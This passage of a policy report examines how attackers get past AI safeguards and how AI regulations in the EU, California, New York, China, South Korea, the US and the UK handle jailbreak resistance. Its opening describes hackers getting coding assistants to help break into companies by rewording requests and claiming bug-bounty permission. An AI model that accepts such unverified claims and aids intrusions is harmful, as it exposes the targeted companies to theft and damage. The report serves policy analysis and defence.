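In other cases, models resisted. One refused to test a company's systems without proof of permission, on the grounds that doing so would be illegal. Sometimes the user got past such objections by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

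How much attackers gained depended on their skill. One built a tool that started with a list of 9,180 systems and took passwords and code from 54, but it had faulty detection rules and features that didn't work. Another had an AI system try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without a successful login. More skilled users built far more effective systems. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) quotes Nick Biasini of Talos advising companies, "Don't trust model guardrails."

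That is sound advice for a company protecting its network, but the records don't show how often safeguards fail. Talos could study only people who left records, and someone who gave up after a refusal would have left few traces of an attack. Much of the material came from commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Attackers may have kept using these tools because they preferred the better models, or because the safeguards were too weak to be worth avoiding. In the second case, stronger safeguards would make more of them switch to other models.

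Uren describes a similar case, based on files that OALABS Research obtained from a hacker's server. The hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, claimed to have permission and got help. Uren thinks an open-weight model could now do the same job, but says the case doesn't necessarily show that safeguards are ineffective, because such requests look like legitimate security work.

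More recent evidence shows attackers using open models heavily. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses attacks that use AI agents. The agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining software made for authorised security tests with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Those resellers sell access to models without the owner's permission. Their customers are presumably paying for closed models that they can't easily or safely use under their own names, so account checks still impose a cost.

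The agency found that attackers were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly, but that it gave them no fundamentally new ability. AI also made the attacks noisy and easy to detect, although the agency warned that this could change. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. A company that fixes its own systems gains protection against these attacks whichever model the attacker uses, while a safeguard on one closed model protects it only from people who would have used that model.

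### One model on many services

An attacker can also switch between services that offer the same model. AISI attributes some of the differences it found to companies' decisions about which products get their best safeguards. A service that lets customers train a model further, or an interface that omits some filters, may also have weaknesses that are difficult to fix. A test of a company's chat app may therefore reveal little about the same model sold to businesses.

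Safeguards on open-weight models can vary even more, because each host decides what to add. AISI ran its July tests of these models through hosts other than the developers. A host could filter every request and search its records for misuse, or rely on general filters like Microsoft's defaults on Foundry. Attackers can also avoid such hosts by renting servers and running the model themselves. The server company would see heavy use of computing power, but it wouldn't normally read the prompts.

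Small deployers would struggle to check any of this. To be 95% confident that fewer than one jailbreak attempt in 100 succeeds, a firm would need 300 independent attempts without a success. If someone took five minutes to judge each reply, testing one configuration would take 25 hours. The firm would also need someone who can write realistic harmful requests and recognise a dangerous answer. A travel agency that adds an assistant to its website probably has no such person, and will rely on the developer's published results even if they came from testing a different product.

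It can also be hard to decide who is responsible for misuse. Suppose the travel agency uses an open-weight model, and a contractor accidentally weakened its refusals while training it to discuss hotels. The host offers a filter for hacking requests, but the agency never switched it on. Someone then uses the assistant to write malicious software. The developer, the contractor, the host and the agency each had a chance to prevent this, and each can blame another. If the host had to keep the filter on unless a customer gave a reason to remove it, the filter would protect many small deployers, and large customers with their own safeguards could still opt out.

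### What a delay is worth

In reply to the displacement argument, AISI says safeguards can be useful even if they only delay misuse. Strong protection on the most capable and widely used models creates what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most attackers can't yet use it cheaply. The first Project Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview in April 2026, about seven months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public.

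The value of this delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers get an equally capable open model five months later. If defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 444 are left when the attackers get it (1,000 × 0.85⁵). If they fix only 5% a month, 774 are left. Safeguards that stop honest engineers from finding and fixing flaws can therefore reduce the advantage they create. Quick trusted access and accurate filters matter more when the gap between closed and open models is short.

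Police action against cybercrime offers some evidence that disruption is worthwhile even when criminals can switch tools. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international effort that has shut down several services used to spread malicious software. Many came back, one within three months. When police closed some services, criminals moved to another called Rhadamanthys, which police later shut down too. The criminals then had to spend time rebuilding their methods, and suppliers became more suspicious of buyers. The parallel with AI is limited because police can't seize every copy of an open-weight model the way they can seize a criminal's server again.

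Closed models also give defenders a chance to see attacks in progress. Anthropic disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign that was using its models in November 2025. The hacker in the OALABS case might have been easier to catch than the low number of flags suggests. A rule sending accounts for review after three flags would have caught the hacker's use of Opus 4.5, if it all went through one account, but not the use of GPT-5.2. Honest security testers would also trigger such a rule, so it should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban.

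This advantage shrinks if the most dangerous people switch to open models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid monitoring. Anthropic also expects that judging how dangerous attackers are from their requests alone will get harder as they build software that links many AI-assisted steps into one attack.

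Making closed models much stricter would do little to stop routine hacking, because attackers already use capable open models. It would mostly inconvenience honest programmers. The case for strict safeguards is stronger for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because even a few months' delay can let defenders repair a lot of software.

Strong safeguards are probably even more worthwhile against biological weapons. AISI cautions that its hacking results can't be applied to other abilities, so the size of the gap in biology could be different. Few people attempt such weapons, so deterring even a handful could prevent most of the harm. Attackers also seem to have fewer alternatives among poorly guarded closed models, since FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in biology even for Grok or Gemini. But anyone using a capable open-weight model with the relevant knowledge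 would avoid all of these defences. Filtering that knowledge out before release may therefore protect better against biological misuse than adding another layer of classifiers to a closed model that already has several.

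## Whether one standard can hold across countries

An attacker in one country can use a model developed in a second and hosted in a third. A common standard would therefore work only if governments required similar protection and trusted each other's tests. By December 2026 the European Union, China, South Korea, California and New York had adopted rules for advanced AI models, while the British and US federal governments relied on tests that developers could decline. Most of the rules require developers to manage serious risks, but none states how hard a model must be to jailbreak.

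### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can then request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Developers of the most capable models can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to show that they meet the Act. Following the Code is optional and does not conclusively prove compliance.

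*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). BillTrack50, a service that summarises bills, puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for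 later ones. A large developer that fails to file a required disclosure statement will also owe $1,000 a day under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026).

The federal government has opposed such state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The federal government's own scheme comes from an order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which asked agencies to design voluntary tests of how well AI models can hack. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline.

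China's State Administration for Market Regulation issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, so it is not binding by itself, but it supports the filing and registration of AI services, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, but the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the cooperation of their developers.

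| Rule | Who is covered | Required jailbreak resistance | Evidence owed | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of the most capable models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | "Sufficiently robust" safeguards | Report to the EU's AI Office before release | AI Office; outside evaluators, if the developer can find qualified ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
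| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | No set level | Published safety plan, and a report on each new model | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, defined partly as in California | No set level | Public safety information and a disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
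| US federal framework | Developers that volunteer | None | Access to the model for up to 30 days | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | None |
| UK testing | Developers that cooperate | None | Access to the model | AI Security Institute | None |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of AI services to the public | No set level for jailbreaks; refuse at least 95% of test questions that call for refusal | Test results and records | The provider, regulators and outside assessors | None in the standard itself |
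| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | No set level | Results of risk management, sent to the science ministry | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000), not yet applied |

The fines differ even more than the duties. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU, $1 million for one violation in California, and a negligible amount in South Korea. The EU can also take a product off its market, which could cost a large developer far more than a fine.

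### A plan, a score or an invitation

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. Suppose one company promises to have outsiders attack every new model for 500 hours, and another promises only to test its safeguards regularly. If each does 100 hours of testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The plan must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to hire any. A company can also weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

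California chose this approach because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the law trusts companies to design their own protections and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerates its safeguards may be in more legal trouble than one that truthfully describes weak ones.

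The main text of China's standard requires that at least 90% of a model's test answers contain none of 31 listed risks. An appendix, offered for reference, adds targets for refusals. Assessors draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The targets are to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

The limit on wrongful refusals is unusual, since neither the European Code nor SB 53 sets one. In the small exam test, Fable 5 blocked 36% of harmless questions, so it would have failed a 5% limit on questions like those. But China's list of questions a model should answer covers subjects such as Chinese history, culture and religion, so a model could meet the limit and still refuse most biology questions.

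The 95% target doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks either. It applies to questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal or harmful content, and a model could refuse nearly all of them when asked plainly but still answer when someone uses a jailbreak. The standard includes a separate instruction for providers to monitor requests for adversarial attacks, but it sets no target for stopping them. The sample is also small enough that a model with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass a 300-question test about one time in ten.

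The European Code requires developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaking and against attempts to retrain the model, but it doesn't set a passing score. A developer must then explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. The developer's report must compare the risk with and without safeguards and include at least five randomly chosen exchanges from each relevant test. This gives officials much more to question than a published plan would, but they still have to decide what "sufficiently robust" means.

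The Code specifically defines the attacker for theft but not for jailbreaking. Developers must protect unpublished weights from outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Jailbreak tests must match the skill of whichever attackers are relevant to the developer's own risk scenarios, so two developers could test against very different people and both conclude that their safeguards are adequate. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related gap in the AI Act, which tells developers which broad risks to assess but not which tests provide meaningful evidence about them.

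The US federal framework is voluntary. The order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence, though the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 under export law ten days later. The tests also measure a model's abilities rather than its safeguards, so two models that are equally good at hacking would get the same result even if one could be jailbroken in minutes and the other took weeks.

### Different lists of harms

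A single standard would need a shared list of dangerous uses, and the existing rules don't have one:

| Harm | EU Code | California | US federal framework | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons | Yes | Yes, if expert-level | No | Only under broad headings such as terrorism |
| Help for a person carrying out a cyberattack | Yes, if large-scale and sophisticated | Not if the person directs the attack | Measures the ability | Only under broad headings |
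| Manipulation of large populations | Yes | No | No | In part, as false and harmful information |
| Calls to overthrow the political system | Not listed | No | No | Yes |

California's SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The hacker described earlier directed two models to break into at least 14 companies, so those attacks would probably not count, however much damage they caused. The European definition covers models that make sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious people, so it could include such attacks if they were large enough.

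California and Europe also differ on when a jailbreak calls for a developer to act. California requires companies to report a critical safety incident mainly after serious harm, or when a model deceives its own developer. A company that learns of a universal jailbreak before anyone has used it to cause harm doesn't have to tell the state. Under the European Code, evidence that safeguards have become materially less effective is a reason to reassess the whole safety framework.

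California and Anthropic measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak no score if another AI model would supply the same help. California's SB 53 excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer there couldn't defend itself by pointing to a competitor's poorly guarded chatbot. This stops two careless companies from each citing the other, but it can also hold a developer responsible for help that an attacker could easily have got from another company's model.

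China's list has the least in common with the others. Of its 31 risks, 8 concern what it calls socialist core values, 9 concern discrimination, and the rest include commercial violations, privacy and inaccurate advice. A Western developer might agree to block weapons requests everywhere but refuse to treat criticism of a government as a comparable danger. Governments could more easily agree on a list limited to mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks, and leave everything else to national law.

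### Different size thresholds

The EU presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally need a full risk assessment in Europe, but SB 53 wouldn't apply to it.

Exempting companies with lower revenue creates another gap. In California, a startup that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $80 million a year has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. It doesn't need a safety plan or a summary of its risk assessments. The state's legislators recognised the risk of exempting smaller companies, writing that these companies' models may one day need further legislation.

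China's standard applies to services that the public can use, so it sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. The US framework bases its threshold on a model's hacking ability, which is closer to what matters for security, but the agencies keep the threshold secret. A developer can calculate how much computing power its model used, but it can't be sure that the model is above the secret threshold until the NSA says so.

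### Protection in every language

Attackers can choose the language of a request as easily as they can choose which model to attack. China's standard requires question banks that cover every language a service supports. California requires a developer to list the languages its model supports but not to report how well the safeguards work in each.

An average refusal rate can hide languages in which the safeguards are weak. Suppose a service supports 50 languages and the assessor asks the same number of harmful questions in each. If the model refused every question in 48 languages and none in the other two, its overall refusal rate would be 96%, enough to pass. An attacker could then get harmful answers by translating questions into either of those two languages. A better rule would set a minimum refusal rate for each language as well as overall.

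Government institutes have tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. In early 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint test with partners including Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the EU. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how they tried more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on two open-weight models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They tested five subjects, including resistance to jailbreaks, and found that the safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm.

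The exercise also compared an AI grader with human readers and found the grader's reliability varied, which makes a per-language standard harder to check. A regulator can't assume a grader validated in English will recognise a harmful answer in Telugu, so the regulator needs fluent readers who also understand the subject. Confirming a jailbreak rate below one in 100 took 300 failed attempts in the earlier example, so confirming it in each of 50 languages would take 15,000. The two models tested had open weights and are now old, so the results don't show how large the gap is on the leading closed models.

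### Secret tests and scarce examiners

Governments may not be able to accept each other's test results if they can't see how the tests work. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official helps to set the standard and then applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to these models.

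Keeping tests secret denies attackers detailed hacking tasks and stops developers from training on the questions. But a European regulator told only that a model passed doesn't know what the test covered. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out independent assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would make the tests more credible to Americans, but foreign governments would still have to trust American institutions. An agreement to share classified tests among a few allies could help those allies but would exclude China, whose developers publish the most capable open-weight models.

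Independent examiners are also hard to find, and the European Code allows for this. It requires outside evaluators for a new model unless the model is no riskier than an older one or the developer can't find anyone qualified. A developer that advertised for 20 business days without appointing an evaluator could proceed after accounting for the added uncertainty. Evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested and experience testing models. They also can't depend financially on the developer, which could rule out a small testing firm that gets most of its income from one company. Ziosi and co-authors likewise conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

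Even a qualified examiner needs time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. SecureBio had 18 days in total to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra. A shortage of examiners makes short schedules more likely, because a developer that is ready to launch won't want to wait for another team to become free.

Under the Code, a developer can't retaliate against outside evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. It may ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The big American bug bounties lack this limit on delay, so researchers could warn a second company sooner if developers applied the European terms everywhere.

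### Foreign developers and downloaded models

The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that sell models in Europe, and the Commission can threaten to close the market to them. California can sue a company with offices and assets in the United States. Neither has much power over a developer that has no local business and lets people download its model's weights from a server abroad.

The laws still cover the original release. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so publishing weights triggers the same reports as launching a chatbot. But the law covers only developers that use enough computing power to train a frontier model, so it doesn't apply to someone who cheaply removes the refusals from a downloaded copy and shares the result.

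The European Code is potentially much stricter about open weights. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand further training as well as jailbreaking, and developers should take into account how they will release the model. Refusal training alone would therefore not be enough for a model with dangerous knowledge. The developer would have to filter the training data, show that the remaining abilities were not dangerous enough to matter, or withhold the weights. The Code lists keeping the weights private at first as one example of a safeguard.

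The Code applies the displacement argument only to weight theft. A developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download, but the requirement to resist jailbreaks has no matching exemption. This difference is defensible because a company can add a filter to a service cheaply, and a jailbroken service may be easier to use than a large model that users have to run themselves.

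Strict laws have not so far made AI developers strict about safety. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in July 2026, using evidence collected up to early June. It failed three of them, xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral came last, although the EU has the most demanding law in the comparison. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and the institute attributed their ratings largely to China's regulations. The evidence predates the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act, so Mistral's grade is better evidence about rules without enforcement than about the Act as a whole.

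Emmerson and colleagues found a similar spread using 19 public tests, which they grouped under the Code's four main risks. On weapons, Anthropic's models scored 85.7 out of 100 for safety, OpenAI's 82.4, DeepSeek's 29.2 and Mistral's 9.4. Scores for the 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points when the team counted each model's worst response to each test item instead of the average. A regulator's choice between those two methods could decide whether a model passes.

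The choice of test matters just as much. In the same study, xAI ranked third overall and second for protection against cyberattacks, scoring 71.2 to Anthropic's 73.3. Yet FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok's cyber safeguards at $24 each. The studies may have covered different versions of Grok, but they also used different attacks. Emmerson and colleagues reworded harmful requests and placed them in realistic scenarios, while FAR.AI combined known jailbreaks. A European regulator that relied on Emmerson and colleagues' kind of test could approve a safeguard that fails against FAR.AI's.

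### Laws that change more slowly than attacks

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about a year and a half later. In between, Anthropic launched Fable 5, rewrote its biology filter and released two successors.

Governments have tried to keep up through regular reviews and updates. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer every year, beginning by January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. China's standard calls for new test questions at least once a month and new filter keywords every week. Monthly updates are fast for a regulator, but a published jailbreak can spread in hours.

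The European Code ties some duties to the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. When developers invent a better way to test safeguards, others may have to adopt it even if the Code's text hasn't changed. This keeps the rule current but makes developers' duties less certain. It also favours companies that can afford to follow the latest research, although the Code lets smaller firms simplify some of their reports.

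Regulators can sometimes use older laws where no AI law exists. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, the inquiry had begun that summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. The inquiry itself doesn't establish that either company broke the law.

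If a company advertises strong protection against weapons requests while its own tests show that the protection rarely works, the FTC could argue under consumer law that it deceived customers. A company that makes no promises is harder to accuse of deception, even if its model is easier to jailbreak. The agency could still call weak safeguards unfair, but it would need some idea of how much protection customers or the public are entitled to expect. Deception cases could also discourage companies from publishing the detailed claims that California's law is meant to encourage.

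### Where the rules are converging

The American states' rules are becoming more alike. Hochul's amendments adopted some of California's key definitions, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a statement from SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to Ziosi and co-authors. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the European Code, so some of the same people are helping shape the rules on both continents.

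A developer can write a single document that covers both Europe's and California's requirements. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) marks which passages come from the European Code and which come from California's SB 53. In November 2025 METR added the California requirements to the existing draft, including reports on risks from a company's internal use of its models. A company that works in both places can keep one set of procedures and send each regulator the parts it requires.

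The example also shows how limited the agreement is. METR points out that the Code lets developers choose risk levels and matching safeguards other than those in the example. Two companies could copy the document and fill in very different levels, which would give them similar paperwork in both places but different protection against jailbreaks.

Joint testing gets closer to a shared measure. After the multilingual exercise, the same network of institutes tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading on cybersecurity. They focused more on how to run such tests than on comparing models, because small differences in method can change the results. British and American testers have also jointly reported how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack. These exercises show that governments can agree on a test and run it together, but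 none of the participants has promised to accept another country's result in place of its own.

California's SB 53 contains a possible template that countries could use to accept each other's safeguard tests. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule, and breaking it counts as breaking California's law. Similarly, a British test of a model's resistance to weapons requests might count in Europe and California if it met an agreed minimum for the attackers' skill, the hours they spent and the languages they tried. Each regulator would still decide whether the result was good enough for its own market. It would also need to see the method and a sample of the evidence, which a classified test would not allow.
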